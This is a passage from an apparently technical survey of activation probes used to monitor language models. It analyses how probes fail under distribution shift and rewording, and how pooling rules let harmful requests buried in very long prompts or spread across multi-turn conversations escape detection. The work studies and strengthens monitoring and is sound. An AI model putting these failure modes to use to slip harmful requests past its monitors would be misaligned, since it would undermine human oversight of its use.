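| Olmo 3.1 (32B) | 0.854 | 0.741 | 0.731 | 0.615 |

The probe trained on Qwen3-Coder's LiveCodeBench programs had an AUROC of 0.903 on LiveCodeBench but 0.648 on BigCodeBench, a drop of 0.255. Most of that drop came from BigCodeBench being harder, since a probe trained on BigCodeBench itself reached only 0.684. In the other direction, every probe trained on BigCodeBench had a higher AUROC on LiveCodeBench. One rose from 0.684 to 0.824, which was still 0.079 below the probe trained on LiveCodeBench.

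The second measure is better for judging transfer because it compares two probes on the same test data. By that measure, XGBoost lost 0.036 to 0.127 in these eight cases. The true losses may be slightly larger, since Klassert tried six choices of token position and reported the one that transferred best. Without a linear probe trained and tested in the same way, we can't tell whether 0.127 is a large loss or a small one. But even boosted trees, which depend on particular coordinates of the final layer, kept a useful ranking when the type of program changed.

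### How a Recursive Feature Machine works

The kernel method of Beaglehole and colleagues and of Mirtaheri and Belkin is called a *Recursive Feature Machine*. Unlike an ordinary RBF kernel, which treats all directions alike, it learns which directions matter and measures distance mainly along those. It uses a Laplace kernel, a relative of the RBF kernel that falls with the distance itself and not with its square:

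$$K_M(x,z)=e^{-d_M(x,z)/L},\qquad d_M(x,z)^2=(x-z)^\top M\,(x-z)$$

Here $d_M$ is the distance between two activations, $L$ is the bandwidth and $M$ is a matrix that sets how much each direction counts. At first $M$ is the identity matrix, which gives ordinary distance. The algorithm then repeats the following steps.

1. It fits a kernel ridge regression with the current distance. The score is $f(z)=\sum_i \alpha_i K_M(z,x_i)$, and the weights are $\alpha=(K+\mu I)^{-1}y$, where $K$ holds the similarities between all pairs of training activations, $y$ holds the labels and $\mu$ sets the strength of the penalty.
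2. At every training activation, it computes the gradient $\nabla f(x_i)$, the direction in which the score rises fastest and how steeply it rises.
3. It multiplies each gradient by its own transpose and averages the results. This average gradient outer product becomes the new $M$:

$$M=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\nabla f(x_i)\,\nabla f(x_i)^\top$$

4. It returns to the first step with the new distance.

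For a direction $v$ of length 1, $v^\top M v$ is the average squared slope of the score along $v$, so the next round gives more weight to directions in which the score changes more. Beaglehole and colleagues ran eight rounds on each layer for most tasks, and Mirtaheri and Belkin ran ten.

The earlier two-coordinate example, with the positive centre at $(2,0)$ and the negative one at $(-2,0)$, shows the effect. Suppose that after the first round the score rises by 1 for each unit of $x_1$ and by 0.1 for each unit of the nuisance $x_2$, at every training point. Then

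$$M=\begin{pmatrix}1 & 0.1\\ 0.1 & 0.01\end{pmatrix}$$

The learned distance reduces the input $(2,4)$'s distance from the positive centre from 4 to $\sqrt{0.01\times 16}=0.4$. With $L=1$, its similarity to that centre rises from 0.02 to 0.67, and the classifier labels it positive. The input $(6,0)$ is still 4 units away, so its similarity stays at 0.02. If all the inputs shift by −2.5 along $x_1$, the positive centre still scores lower than the negative one, at −0.14 against −0.08. Learning the distance fixes the kernel's sensitivity to irrelevant directions but not its failures along relevant ones.

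The learned distance also depends entirely on the training data. If the first round uses a spurious feature, the score will change steeply along that feature's direction, and the next round will give the direction more weight. Unlike a tree, however, the method is rotationally invariant, because rotating the activations rotates the gradients and $M$ with them.

When every gradient points the same way, as in this example, $M$ has a single direction $g$ and the distance reduces to $|g^\top(x-z)|$. The classifier's score then depends on only one weighted sum of the coordinates, as a linear probe's does, but it can both rise and fall as that sum grows. With real activations, $M$ usually has several important directions. Its *top eigenvector* is the direction along which the score has the largest average squared slope, and Beaglehole and colleagues extract the top few eigenvectors as features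 for their detectors.

### A kernel and two linear probes on HaluEval

HaluEval is a benchmark of correct answers and hallucinated ones, which sound plausible but contain made-up or false statements. Beaglehole and colleagues trained detectors on its question-answering part, using the last token's activation at each layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They tested the detectors on other question-answering examples and on HaluEval's general part, which has a wider range of requests. They compared Recursive Feature Machines with logistic regression and linear regression (ridge regression on the labels). The top three rows of the table use the best single layer, and the bottom four combine all layers.

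| Detector | Question answering, accuracy | General, accuracy | General, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 92.8% | 71.0% | 0.244 |
| Linear regression | 92.0% | 78.6% | 0.617 |
| Kernel | 91.6% | 82.0% | 0.669 |
| Logistic regression, combined by logistic regression | 93.5% | 81.8% | 0.638 |
| Linear regression, combined by linear regression | 92.9% | 84.0% | 0.711 |
| Kernel, combined by linear regression | 93.7% | 84.6% | 0.721 |
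| Kernel, combined by a second kernel | 93.8% | 83.7% | 0.720 |

On a single layer, the order of the three methods reversed. The kernel had the lowest accuracy on question answering and the highest on the general part. It lost 9.6 points, linear regression lost 13.4 and logistic regression lost 21.8. One would expect the kernel to lose the most if flexible probes overfit to their training dataset.

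Before crediting the kernel, one has to ask whether logistic regression failed to rank the answers or merely had a bad threshold. Beaglehole and colleagues report no AUROC for this test, but accuracy and F1 together contain part of the answer. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of alarms that are correct) and recall (the share of positives caught). If $E$ is the share of answers that a detector gets wrong, then the share of all answers that it correctly flags is

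$$\mathrm{TP}=\frac{F_1\,E}{2\,(1-F_1)}$$

For logistic regression, this comes to 4.7% of the test set. For linear regression it is 17.2% and for the kernel 18.2%.

To turn these figures into detection rates, we need to know what share of the test answers are hallucinated. Another detector in the comparison, LLM-Check, correctly flagged only about 0.4% of the answers but was right 67.3% of the time. It probably flagged almost no answers, which would mean that about a third of them are hallucinated. On that assumption, the single-layer detectors performed roughly as follows.

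| Detector | Hallucinated answers flagged | Correct answers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 14% | 1% |
| Linear regression | 52% | 8% |
| Kernel | 55% | 5% |

Logistic regression missed most hallucinations but raised very few false alarms. A threshold set too high would produce this pattern, and a lower one would have caught more. The kernel's lead over linear regression is harder to explain by the choice of threshold, because the kernel flagged more of the hallucinated answers and fewer of the correct ones, regardless of the true share of hallucinations. With its threshold lowered to match linear regression's false alarm rate, the kernel would have caught at least as many hallucinations as it did at its original threshold, so it ranked the answers better near that point.

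The threshold explanation for logistic regression isn't certain either. Each single-layer detector includes a constant that acts as its threshold, and Beaglehole and colleagues don't state which examples they used to fit it. If they used the question-answering data, the scores of hallucinated answers must have dropped on the general part. If they used the general part, the low detection rate would instead suggest that the detector ranks answers poorly, because a well-fitted detector seldom gives any answer a probability above one half when the signal is weak and only a third of the answers are positive.

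The results were similar on FAVA, another hallucination benchmark in the same study whose training texts also come from a separate set. Logistic regression again had a very low F1, 0.235 against 0.603 for linear regression and 0.614 for the kernel. When prompted directly, Llama detected no hallucinations on FAVA and was right 54.3% of the time, so about 46% of the texts are probably hallucinated. If so, logistic regression flagged about 14% of the hallucinated texts and 6% of the others, while the kernel flagged about 63% and 35%. The two detectors used very different thresholds, so their F1 scores greatly exaggerate the difference in how well they ranked the texts. Their accuracies differed by only six points, on test sets of 100 texts.

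### What combining the layers changed

Combining the layers nearly removed the gap on HaluEval's general part. Linear regression rose to 84.0%, slightly above the version that used kernels throughout. But this was no longer a pure test of transfer, because the combined detectors had already learned from the kind of data on which they were tested. Beaglehole and colleagues trained each layer's probe on the question-answering data, then fitted the rule for combining layers on a validation set of about 2,250 labelled examples, half of the general part itself.

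For logistic regression, each layer contributed a single number, the activation's position along the direction learned from question answering. The new labels could change only the weight given to each layer and the constant in the rule that combined them. These changes raised accuracy from 71.0% to 81.8%, and the share of answers correctly flagged from 4.7% to 16%. So the old directions still carried a good deal of information about hallucinations in the new data. The experiment doesn't separate the benefit of the new constant from the benefit of using more layers.

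The most accurate detector on the general part, at 84.6%, was also linear when scoring new texts, despite its name. It took one direction per layer from the kernel method and added up a text's positions along those directions, with weights from linear regression. This makes it a linear probe on the activations of all the layers together, with the kernel used only to choose the directions. The single-layer kernel detector seems to have worked in a similar way, using the top two directions and a constant. If so, it beat linear regression because it chose better directions, and, unlike those of an ordinary kernel classifier, its scores would not fade on texts far from the training data.

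Beaglehole and colleagues also tuned the methods by different amounts. They tried 30 combinations of bandwidth and penalty for the kernel and 11 penalties for linear regression, but left logistic regression at scikit-learn's default settings. The default penalty may have suited the question-answering data well and the general part badly. The two linear probes were 7.6 points apart on the general part, more than twice the 3.4 points between linear regression and the kernel, so how they fitted a linear probe mattered more than whether they used a kernel. Anyone who had chosen among the three single-layer detectors by accuracy on question answering would have picked logistic regression, the worst of them on the new data.

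## What happens when the wording changes but the meaning does not?

Rewording a text changes less than moving to a new dataset, because the meaning and the correct label stay the same. But the model's activation still changes, and the effect on the probe's score depends more on the direction of that change than on its size.

### A displacement in a random direction

Suppose activations are standardised and have 4,096 independent coordinates. A typical activation is then about 64 units from the mean, and two unrelated activations are about 91 units apart. Suppose also that rewording adds a vector $\delta$ in a random direction.

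The change in the linear score, $w^\top\delta$, is zero on average, and its standard deviation is

$$\frac{\lVert w\rVert\,\lVert\delta\rVert}{\sqrt{4096}} = \frac{\lVert w\rVert\,\lVert\delta\rVert}{64}$$

The change is small because, in so many dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to $w$.

For an RBF classifier, the squared distance to each training activation becomes

$$\lVert x+\delta-x_i\rVert^2 = \lVert x-x_i\rVert^2 + 2\,\delta^\top(x-x_i) + \lVert\delta\rVert^2$$

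The middle term usually has little effect, for the same reason. The last term is the same for every training point, so the displacement multiplies every similarity by about $\exp(-\lVert\delta\rVert^2/2\sigma^2)$. For a displacement of length $2\sigma$, that factor is 0.135. This shrinks the whole score towards the intercept $b$. If $b$ is 0, most decisions at a threshold of 0 stay the same, but a monitor with a higher threshold starts to miss positives.

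Each coordinate moves by about $\lVert\delta\rVert/64$, so a test in the tree changes its result only if the coordinate it checks was roughly that close to the cut-off. The table assumes that $w$ has length 1 and that each test in the tree splits a different coordinate at its median.

| Length of the random displacement | 6.4 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical change in the linear score | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
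| Factor on RBF similarities, bandwidth 45 | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.37 |
| Factor on RBF similarities, bandwidth 16 | 0.92 | 0.135 | 0.0003 |
| Chance that one tree test changes | 3% | 15% | 25% |
| Chance that at least one of six tests changes | 18% | 62% | 82% |

If the class means are 4 units apart along $w$, the longest of these displacements lowers a linear probe's accuracy only from 97.7% to 92.1%. The RBF classifier's result depends heavily on its bandwidth. For activations like these, scikit-learn's default is about 45, wide enough to tolerate all but the longest displacement. A single tree is fragile because a change in the outcome of one test can send the input to a leaf with the opposite label, but averaging many trees removes much of this fragility.

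### Why rewording is not random

Rewording moves activations along particular directions, such as from formal to casual or from a question to a command. If a rewording shifts the activation by $\delta$, at an angle $\theta$ to the probe's weight vector $w$, the linear score changes by $\lVert w\rVert\,\lVert\delta\rVert\cos\theta$. Even at 84 degrees, which is nearly perpendicular, $\cos\theta$ is about 0.1. With $\lVert w\rVert = 1$, a shift of length 32 then changes the score by about 3.2, roughly six times the change from a typical random displacement. If the shift lowers the score, a typical positive example, 2 units above the boundary, ends up on the wrong side.

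A probe's weights can easily align with style if harmful and benign training texts come from different sources. Suppose the first coordinate measures content and the second measures style, each with a standard deviation of 1 within a class. The harmful class is centred at $(1,2)$ and the benign class at $(-1,-2)$, so the class means are twice as far apart in style as in content.

The best linear probe has weights proportional to $(1,2)$ and is 98.7% accurate. Rewriting the harmful requests in the benign style moves their centre to $(1,-2)$, and the probe then catches only 9% of them. A tree with one split catches only 2%, because it splits on style. An RBF classifier or a nearest-neighbour rule also tends to classify them as benign, since their centre is 2 units from the benign centre and 4 from the original harmful one.

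The classifiers fail together because they all learned from data in which style and content almost always agreed. None of the inputs they fail on is far from the training data. A probe that used only content would be 84% accurate both before and after the rewrite, but anyone choosing between probes by their accuracy on in-distribution data would reject it.

### Harmless requests in a harmful style

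Probes that detect harmful requests seem to fail in a similar way. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained classifiers on activations from three open models, using several public collections of harmful and benign prompts. Accuracy was above 98% on held-out prompts from the training collections but close to zero on some new collections of harmful prompts.

Cheng Wang and co-authors trained classifiers on model activations, using benign instructions from Alpaca and harmful prompts from BeaverTailsEval, then tested them on AdvBench, another set of harmful prompts. With last-layer activations, accuracy fell from over 99% to 34% for Gemma-3-4B, 42% for Llama-3.1-8B and 43% for Qwen2.5-14B. Wang withdrew the paper in November 2025, citing errors in the experimental procedure, and posted a revised version with these results in December.

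AdvBench contains only harmful prompts, so these accuracies are detection rates at a single threshold and don't show how well the probes still ranked harmful prompts above benign ones. Sentence form may explain part of the fall. AdvBench consists of commands, as does most of Alpaca, while many BeaverTailsEval prompts are questions. A probe that had learned to distinguish commands from questions would classify AdvBench prompts as benign.

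Wang and colleagues also tried naive Bayes, a classifier that needs no language model at all. It counts how often each word or short phrase $u$ occurs in a text and adds up the evidence:

$$s = \text{constant} + \sum_u n_u \log\frac{p(u\mid\text{harmful})}{p(u\mid\text{benign})}$$

Here $n_u$ is the count, and the two probabilities come from the training texts. Naive Bayes did about as well as the probes, but similar accuracy doesn't prove that two classifiers use the same cues. A test that separated the wording from the meaning provides stronger evidence.

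In this test, a language model rewrote the harmful prompts, replacing harmful words with harmless ones that look or sound similar and keeping the grammar and length the same. One example in its instructions was changing "bomb" to "book". The correct label for the rewritten prompts is benign. On Gemma's activations, a support vector machine, logistic regression and a network with 100 hidden units were all 99.0% accurate in-distribution, but their accuracy fell to about 23–30% on the rewritten prompts, which means they flagged at least 70% of these harmless requests as harmful.

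Some of those false alarms may be understandable. Another suggested replacement turns "launder money" into "lauder clothes", which a model could mistake for a misspelling of something suspicious. But a further test suggests that the sentence patterns were the main cause. When Wang and colleagues had the cleaned texts paraphrased to change their phrasing and structure, accuracy rose to 82.7% for the support vector machine and 90.2% for the network.

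All the paraphrased texts were harmless, so the test measured only false alarms, and a classifier that never raised an alarm would have scored 100%. The network raised false alarms on 9.8% of the texts and the support vector machine on 17.3%, but this difference could simply mean that the network's threshold was higher. It does not show that a nonlinear probe copes better with paraphrase, because the test did not measure how many paraphrased harmful requests either classifier would catch.

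The comparison isn't evidence about how RBF kernels behave either, because the paper doesn't name the kernel its support vector machine used. It groups the method with linear ones, but scikit-learn's standard version uses an RBF kernel by default.

Wang and colleagues' experiments support the claim that probes learn superficial patterns when style correlates with the label in the training data. They don't support the broader conclusion that learning such patterns is inherent to probing, because all three classifiers learned from the same collections, which had that correlation. Tsatsos trained linear probes on prompts in which safe and unsafe requests share alarming words, and those probes still ranked requests well.

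When prompted to judge each request, the three models themselves also correctly classified at least 96.5% of the harmful prompts in two collections and at least 99.8% of the benign prompts in two others. This doesn't guarantee that a better probe would do as well, because the question makes the model compute an answer that it may not compute when it only reads the request.

Two other studies separate vocabulary from harm. *The Illusion of Intent* reports that linear probes' AUROC fell from 1.0 to below 0.10 after highly predictive words were removed. An AUROC that low means harmful prompts scored lower than benign ones in over 90% of pairs, whereas losing the information would have left it at about 0.5. The edit evidently reversed the order of the two classes, so it shows how strongly the probes respond to those words, but not whether any other signal remained. Schwarz (2026), in *The Entanglement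 Wall*, compared harmful requests with benign ones matched for surface form, and describes the probes as detectors of risk that can't judge context.

### Two conflicting results on paraphrases

Two studies that used questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, got very different results on paraphrases. *The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reported an AUROC of 0.926 for a probe that detects correct answers. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (Zolfaghari, 2026) reported 0.52 to 0.59 for probes that detect a kind of trained dishonesty.

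| | Cho and colleagues | Zolfaghari |
|---|---|---|
| What the probe tells apart | Correct and incorrect answers in one model | Two fine-tuned versions of a model |
| What changed in the text | A short phrase before the answer | The words or structure of the question |
| AUROC on the original wording | 0.94 | At least 0.9997 |
| AUROC after rewording | 0.926 | 0.52–0.59 |

Cho and colleagues made four variants of each answer by adding a prefix such as "To be precise," or "Simply put," and used the unchanged answer as a fifth. They trained the probe on original answers and tested it on the variants, using questions it had not seen in training. The probe uses the activation at the last token, which comes after the whole answer, so a phrase at the front probably has little effect on it. The result shows that the probe tolerates a prefix. This is a much weaker claim than tolerating paraphrase,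 because the question and the words of the answer stayed the same.

The reported 7.2% drop in AUROC is measured from 0.998 on the training data, so it includes ordinary overfitting. The same model's AUROC was 0.94 on unseen questions with the original wording, which suggests that the prefixes lowered AUROC by around 0.01.

Zolfaghari reworded questions much more thoroughly, by replacing words with synonyms, rearranging sentences, or translating the question into another language and back. But the linear probes had the unusual task of telling apart activations from two versions of the same model, one fine-tuned on correct answers and the other on plausible wrong ones. Zolfaghari trained one such probe for each of five models.

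The probes transferred well to MMLU, a set of exam questions on other subjects, with AUROCs of 0.91 to 1.00. It would be strange if replacing a few words hurt the probes far more than switching to different questions. The amount of rewording also hardly mattered. For Llama-3.1-8B, AUROC was 0.587 with synonyms, 0.593 with rearranged sentences and 0.579 after translation into another language and back.

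A difference in the fine-tuned models could explain both facts. Zolfaghari lost the original computing environment, and the models in the paraphrase test may have had different fine-tuning settings from those in the main experiment. In a control experiment, a probe could distinguish two versions fine-tuned on data unrelated to honesty, with an AUROC of at least 0.99 from the first layer onwards. Any fine-tuning changes the activations in ways a probe can detect, so a probe trained on one pair of models may fail on another pair regardless of the wording.

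Testing the second pair of models on the original questions would show whether the paraphrases lowered AUROC, since a value near 0.5 there too would rule them out as the cause. The two existing results don't give a range for how much a realistic paraphrase lowers performance, because one comes from a test that barely changes the text, and the other may reflect a change of model.

Neither study compares classifier families on reworded text. Cho and colleagues did fit nearest neighbours and a kernel support vector machine to activations reduced to eight dimensions. On the original wording, both usually came within about 0.02 of the linear probe's AUROC. Their explanation is that correct and incorrect answers each form a single cluster, and the two clusters differ mainly in their average position, so a curved boundary adds little.

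### Typos, word order and translation

Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, altered true and false statements by adding one to five typos, inserting stray punctuation every 5 to 25 characters, rearranging them into the word order of the *Star Wars* character Yoda, negating them, and translating them into French and Spanish. They tested ten models with a linear probe and a network with three hidden layers.

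Unlike the other studies, this one retrained each probe on the altered texts. This measures how well a probe could separate true from false statements if its builder had prepared for the change. A probe trained only on the original wording would usually do worse.

They summarised the results by how quickly AUROC fell as *perplexity* rose. Perplexity measures how unexpected a text is to the language model:

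$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log P(u_i\mid u_{<i})\right)$$

Here $P(u_i\mid u_{<i})$ is the probability that the model gives to token $i$ after the tokens before it. On simple statements about topics such as cities and animals, both probes for Llama-3.1-8B started with an AUROC of at least 0.96. The linear probe had a slope of −0.43, and the network probe had a slope of −0.46.

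The difference between the slopes is too small to favour either the linear probe or the network. If the network could recover information that the linear probe had lost, its AUROC should have fallen more slowly. The similar slopes suggest that the altered wording weakened the signal in the activations, which a different decision rule can't restore. The practical size of the loss is harder to judge. Haller and colleagues call the slopes standardised, but they report −1.76 for the network on MMLU, and a slope standardised in both variables can't be below −1.

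Translation barely raised the texts' perplexity, yet it sharply lowered AUROC, even for retrained probes. Kantamneni and colleagues' "living room" feature also failed in French, but that was a fixed feature that responded to an English phrase. The drop for retrained probes suggests that training data in the right language doesn't fully solve the problem, although machine-translation errors could also have changed whether some statements were true.

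Negation, by contrast, left AUROC unchanged, although Levinstein and Herrmann had earlier found that a probe trained on ordinary statements failed on negated ones. Haller and colleagues conclude that this failure came from the trained probe and that the model's representation of truth is robust to negation.

The first half of that conclusion is sounder than the second. Negation reverses the correct label, so it changes more than the wording. A probe that responds to how well "Paris" goes with "France" would give a high score to both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France". If every statement in the new dataset is negated, retraining can fix this by reversing the sign of every weight, and AUROC stays the same even if the activations contain no information about whether the negated sentence is true. A dataset that mixed ordinary and negated statements would be a better test.

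### The same medical fact in four styles

Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026) ran the most controlled test of rewording on a fixed probe in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*. They paired each of 500 medical exam questions with a correct and an incorrect answer, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write every pair in four styles: a textbook, a message to a patient, an abbreviated clinical note and casual internet prose. They trained logistic regression probes on activations from four open models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, using 400 of the questions in textbook style, and tested the probes on the other 100 in all four styles.

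The average AUROC on textbook prose was 0.775. It fell by 0.095 on average across the other three styles, and clinical notes were the hardest for every model. When another language model, Gemini 3 Flash, wrote the texts, the average drop was 0.079. Mishra and colleagues chose the best layer for each style using the test texts, which may make the results look better than they are. With other ways of choosing the layer, the drop ranged from 0.080 to 0.160.

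Mishra and colleagues also trained a network with 128 hidden units on the same activations. Its AUROC was on average 0.037 higher than the linear probe's, and the two confidence intervals overlapped in 15 of 16 combinations of model and style. They call this no meaningful gain, but 0.037 is nearly two-fifths of the average loss from a change of style, and with 200 test texts per style, the intervals are too wide to rule out a real advantage. The network's flexibility at least didn't make it worse on new styles.

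A simpler probe lost less. The difference-of-means probe lost 0.075, against 0.095 for logistic regression.

| Model | Logistic regression's loss | Difference of means' loss |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.064 | 0.045 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.085 | 0.079 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.126 | 0.073 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.104 | 0.101 |

On clinical notes, the difference-of-means probe had a higher AUROC than logistic regression for every model, by 0.070 on average. Logistic regression's L2 penalty was probably too weak for 800 training texts and more than 2,000 coordinates, since a heavier penalty would have brought logistic regression closer to the difference-of-means probe. Mishra and colleagues instead suggest that the penalty made the probe too dependent on textbook style.

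Training on all four styles, with the same number of facts, raised AUROC on the three non-textbook styles by 0.061 on average and lowered it by at most 0.03 on textbook prose. The gain on clinical notes was over 0.12 for Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3-8B. Variety itself may not explain the improvement, though, because a probe trained only on messages to patients had an average AUROC of 0.728 across the four styles, compared with 0.729 for one trained on the mixture.

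The threshold was much less stable than the ranking. For one model, the probability cut-off that best separated correct from incorrect answers ranged from 0.04 to 1.00 depending on the style.

Language models produced all the rewritten texts, and their casual prose may differ from a patient's. On 84 questions that members of the public had posted online, the textbook-trained probe still had an AUROC of 0.695 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.680 for Llama-3-8B, but only 0.606 and 0.542 for the two Gemma models. These questions also differ from the exam in subject and difficulty, so style may not explain the lower figures.

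Moving to another exam lowered AUROC more than changing the style did. AUROC fell by 0.12 on the medical questions in MMLU and by 0.21 on MedMCQA, a collection of Indian medical entrance questions. To check whether the format of the questions was responsible, Mishra and colleagues rewrote 100 MedMCQA questions in the format of the training exam and left the answers unchanged. AUROC was 0.561 before the rewrite and 0.559 after it. They suspect the loss comes from how MedMCQA's authors wrote the wrong answers, but they haven't tested this directly.

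## How much of a monitor's failure comes from combining tokens?

In very long prompts, the pooling rule, which a monitor uses to combine all the tokens into one score, can account for nearly all of its missed attacks. A probe scores one activation at a time, but a prompt may contain a million tokens. When Google DeepMind tested probes on Gemini, one kind of linear probe missed 99% of the attacks in very long prompts with one pooling rule and less than 2% with another.

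### Pooling before or after scoring

*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) writes a probe as $f(X) = g(\phi(X))$, where $X$ contains the activations of all the tokens, $\phi$ pools them into one vector and $g$ turns that vector into a score. Many monitors instead score each token first and then pool the scores. The order makes no difference for a linear probe that pools by averaging, because the average of the scores equals the score of the average activation.

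For a tree or a kernel method, the order of pooling and scoring matters. If 1% of a text's tokens are harmful, its average activation is only 1% of the way from the benign centre to the harmful one, so a tree that pools first will almost certainly send the text to a benign leaf. A tree that scores each token first can still put the harmful tokens in a harmful leaf, and whether they affect the result then depends on the pooling rule.

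With $s_j$ as the score of token $j$ and $n$ as the number of tokens, the main rules for pooling scores are:

- Mean pooling takes the average, $\frac{1}{n}\sum_j s_j$.
- A moving-average maximum updates a running average, $m_j = \alpha s_j + (1-\alpha)\,m_{j-1}$, and takes its highest value. Kramár and colleagues use $\alpha = 0.5$, so the latest three tokens make up 87.5% of the average. They credit the method to Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*.
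- Rolling-window pooling averages every run of $w$ consecutive tokens and takes the highest of these averages.
- Attention pooling takes a weighted average, $\sum_j e^{a_j}s_j / \sum_j e^{a_j}$, where $a_j$ is a second learned score for how much token $j$ should count.

If a text has 10 harmful tokens that score 5 and 990 benign tokens that score −1, the average score is −0.94. A monitor with a threshold of 0 misses the text if it uses the average, but catches it if it uses the maximum, which is 5. The table compares rules for combining token scores when the harmful tokens are next to each other and when they are evenly spread out. The last column gives the typical score of a harmless text with a million tokens, if the token scores vary independently around −1 with a standard deviation of 1.

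| Pooling rule | Harmful tokens together | Harmful tokens spread out | A million benign tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | −0.94 | −0.94 | −1.0 |
| Attention, harmful tokens' $a_j$ higher by 5 | 2.6 | 2.6 | −1.0 |
| Rolling window of 10 | 5.0 | −0.4 | 0.5 |
| Moving-average maximum | 5.0 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| Maximum | 5.0 | 5.0 | 3.8 |

How well attention pooling works depends on the length of the text, although it looks like the best choice here. The 10 harmful tokens get 60% of the total weight when there are 990 other tokens, but only 0.15% when there are a million, which lowers the score to −0.99. To keep the score above 0, the harmful tokens' $a_j$ must exceed the other tokens' by 3 in the shorter text and by 9.9 in the longer one. Training a probe only on short texts doesn't require it to learn the larger gap.

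The maximum has the opposite problem, since every extra token is another chance of a false alarm. With a threshold of 3, it would flag about 3% of harmless texts with 1,000 tokens and nearly all of those with a million. Averaging over a few tokens first removes much of the noise, which is why the rolling window gives the long harmless text a score of only 0.5. Averaging would help less with real token scores, because they are correlated.

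Taking the maximum score over all tokens works especially badly with a single decision tree. Suppose one benign token in 1,000 lands in the leaf with the highest harm score. Almost every text of 10,000 tokens then contains at least one such token, so harmful and harmless texts get the same maximum score and no threshold can separate them. A linear score has no upper limit, so a harmful passage can still score higher than every benign token.

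### Long prompts and long conversations on Gemini

Kramár and colleagues trained their cyberattack probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash and deliberately kept some kinds of text out of the training data.

| Texts | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short attacks | yes | yes | yes |
| Short ordinary traffic | yes | yes | yes |
| Short harmless security questions | yes | no | yes |
| Multi-turn attacks and harmless security conversations | yes | no | yes |
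| Long attacks and long ordinary coding prompts | no | no | yes |
| Jailbreaks and automated red teaming | no | no | yes |

Each long prompt combines a short request with public code repositories. The harmless ones average more than 900,000 tokens. In the long attacks, the harmful request comes at the start, at the end or just before the last repository. The multi-turn attacks start with harmless messages and gradually become harmful. The training set had only 41 of them, compared with 1,928 short attacks.

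The threshold for each probe is the one that minimises a weighted error on the validation texts:

$$\text{weighted error} = \frac{\sum_i w_i e_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Here $e_i$ is the error rate on dataset $i$. The weight $w_i$ is 5 for missed attacks, 2 for false alarms on harmless security texts and 50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic. All the validation texts are short, so this procedure does not correct a threshold for the effect of length.

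| Probe and pooling | Long attacks missed | Long ordinary prompts flagged | Multi-turn attacks missed | Harmless security conversations flagged | Weighted test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 99.13% | 0.5% | 63.32% | 8.20% | 6.18% |
| Linear, moving-average maximum | 1.73% | 13.55% | 5.41% | 75.41% | 8.63% |
| Attention | 87.88% | 0.0% | 35.91% | 3.28% | 3.53% |
| Attention in training, maximum in use | 0.0% | 43.97% | 2.70% | 70.49% | 21.93% |
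| Rolling attention (selected) | 3.03% | 1.23% | 26.25% | 11.48% | 2.64% |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 1.34% | 1.17% | 29.34% | 4.92% | 2.38% |

The first two rows use the same training procedure, and the moving average is applied only after training, so the linear scores must have contained enough information to find nearly all the long attacks. With mean pooling, the probe flagged 0.87% of long attacks and 0.5% of harmless long prompts, which is hardly better than flagging at random.

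Attention probes are nonlinear, but they failed in the same way as linear probes. Both missed long attacks when they averaged token scores, and both raised many more false alarms when they took the maximum. An attention probe passes each token's activation through a small neural network with two layers of 100 units before pooling. The plain version, which pools with a weighted average, missed 88% of long attacks, which is consistent with the rest of the prompt taking most of the weight. With a maximum instead, it missed none but flagged 44% of ordinary long prompts.

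The selected probe calculates a weighted average within each window of 10 tokens and then takes the highest result. A harmful token therefore shares the weight with only nine others, however long the prompt is. The probe was trained without long prompts, yet it missed only 3.03% of long attacks and flagged 1.23% of ordinary long prompts.

Multi-turn conversations remained difficult. A harmless discussion of security may contain a few words that look like an attack, and with $\alpha = 0.5$ three or four such tokens are enough to push the moving average up. The linear probe with this rule flagged 75.41% of the harmless conversations. If the set had 61 conversations, as the published percentages suggest, the probe flagged 46 of them, and the gap between 8.20% and 11.48% is two conversations, too few to rank the probes with those rates.

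A higher threshold wouldn't have fixed the moving-average probe on conversations. Kramár and colleagues repeated the analysis with a weight of 1 for missed attacks, which favours higher thresholds. The probe then missed 13.13% of multi-turn attacks and still flagged 67.21% of the harmless conversations. The change worked much better on long prompts, where false alarms fell from 13.55% to 4.19% and misses rose only from 1.73% to 4.76%. So the threshold caused a good part of the probe's errors on long prompts, but in conversations the probe also did poorly at ranking attacks above harmless inputs.

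The weighted error obscures some of these differences. The mean-pooled linear probe has a lower weighted error than the moving-average version, despite missing nearly every long attack, because a false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a miss. With the alternative weights, the plain attention probe had an error of 0.94% and missed 92% of long attacks, while the selected probe had an error of 0.88% and missed 10%. The separate error rates are therefore more useful for judging how a probe handles long prompts.

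### Random seeds and the cost of long training texts

For each kind of probe, Kramár and colleagues chose the best of 100 random seeds (sets of starting values) by its weighted error on the validation texts. Compared with the median seed, this lowered the weighted test error by 0.8 percentage points on average, though the median reduction was only 0.3. Changing the architecture lowered the error more, from 6.4% for the mean-pooled linear probe to 2.5% for the best architecture, using the median seed for each. They describe this 3.9-point drop as over 13 times the gain from choosing a seed, which is based on the median reduction. It is about five times the average reduction.

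How much the seed matters also depends on pooling. The best seed on the test data beat the median seed by only 0.3 points for the mean-pooled linear probe, but by 3.7 points for the linear probe with a moving-average maximum. A maximum depends on a few extreme tokens, so small changes in the weights can have large effects. The validation texts were little help in finding the better seeds. The seed selected using them had an error of 8.6%, slightly worse than the median seed's 8.4%.

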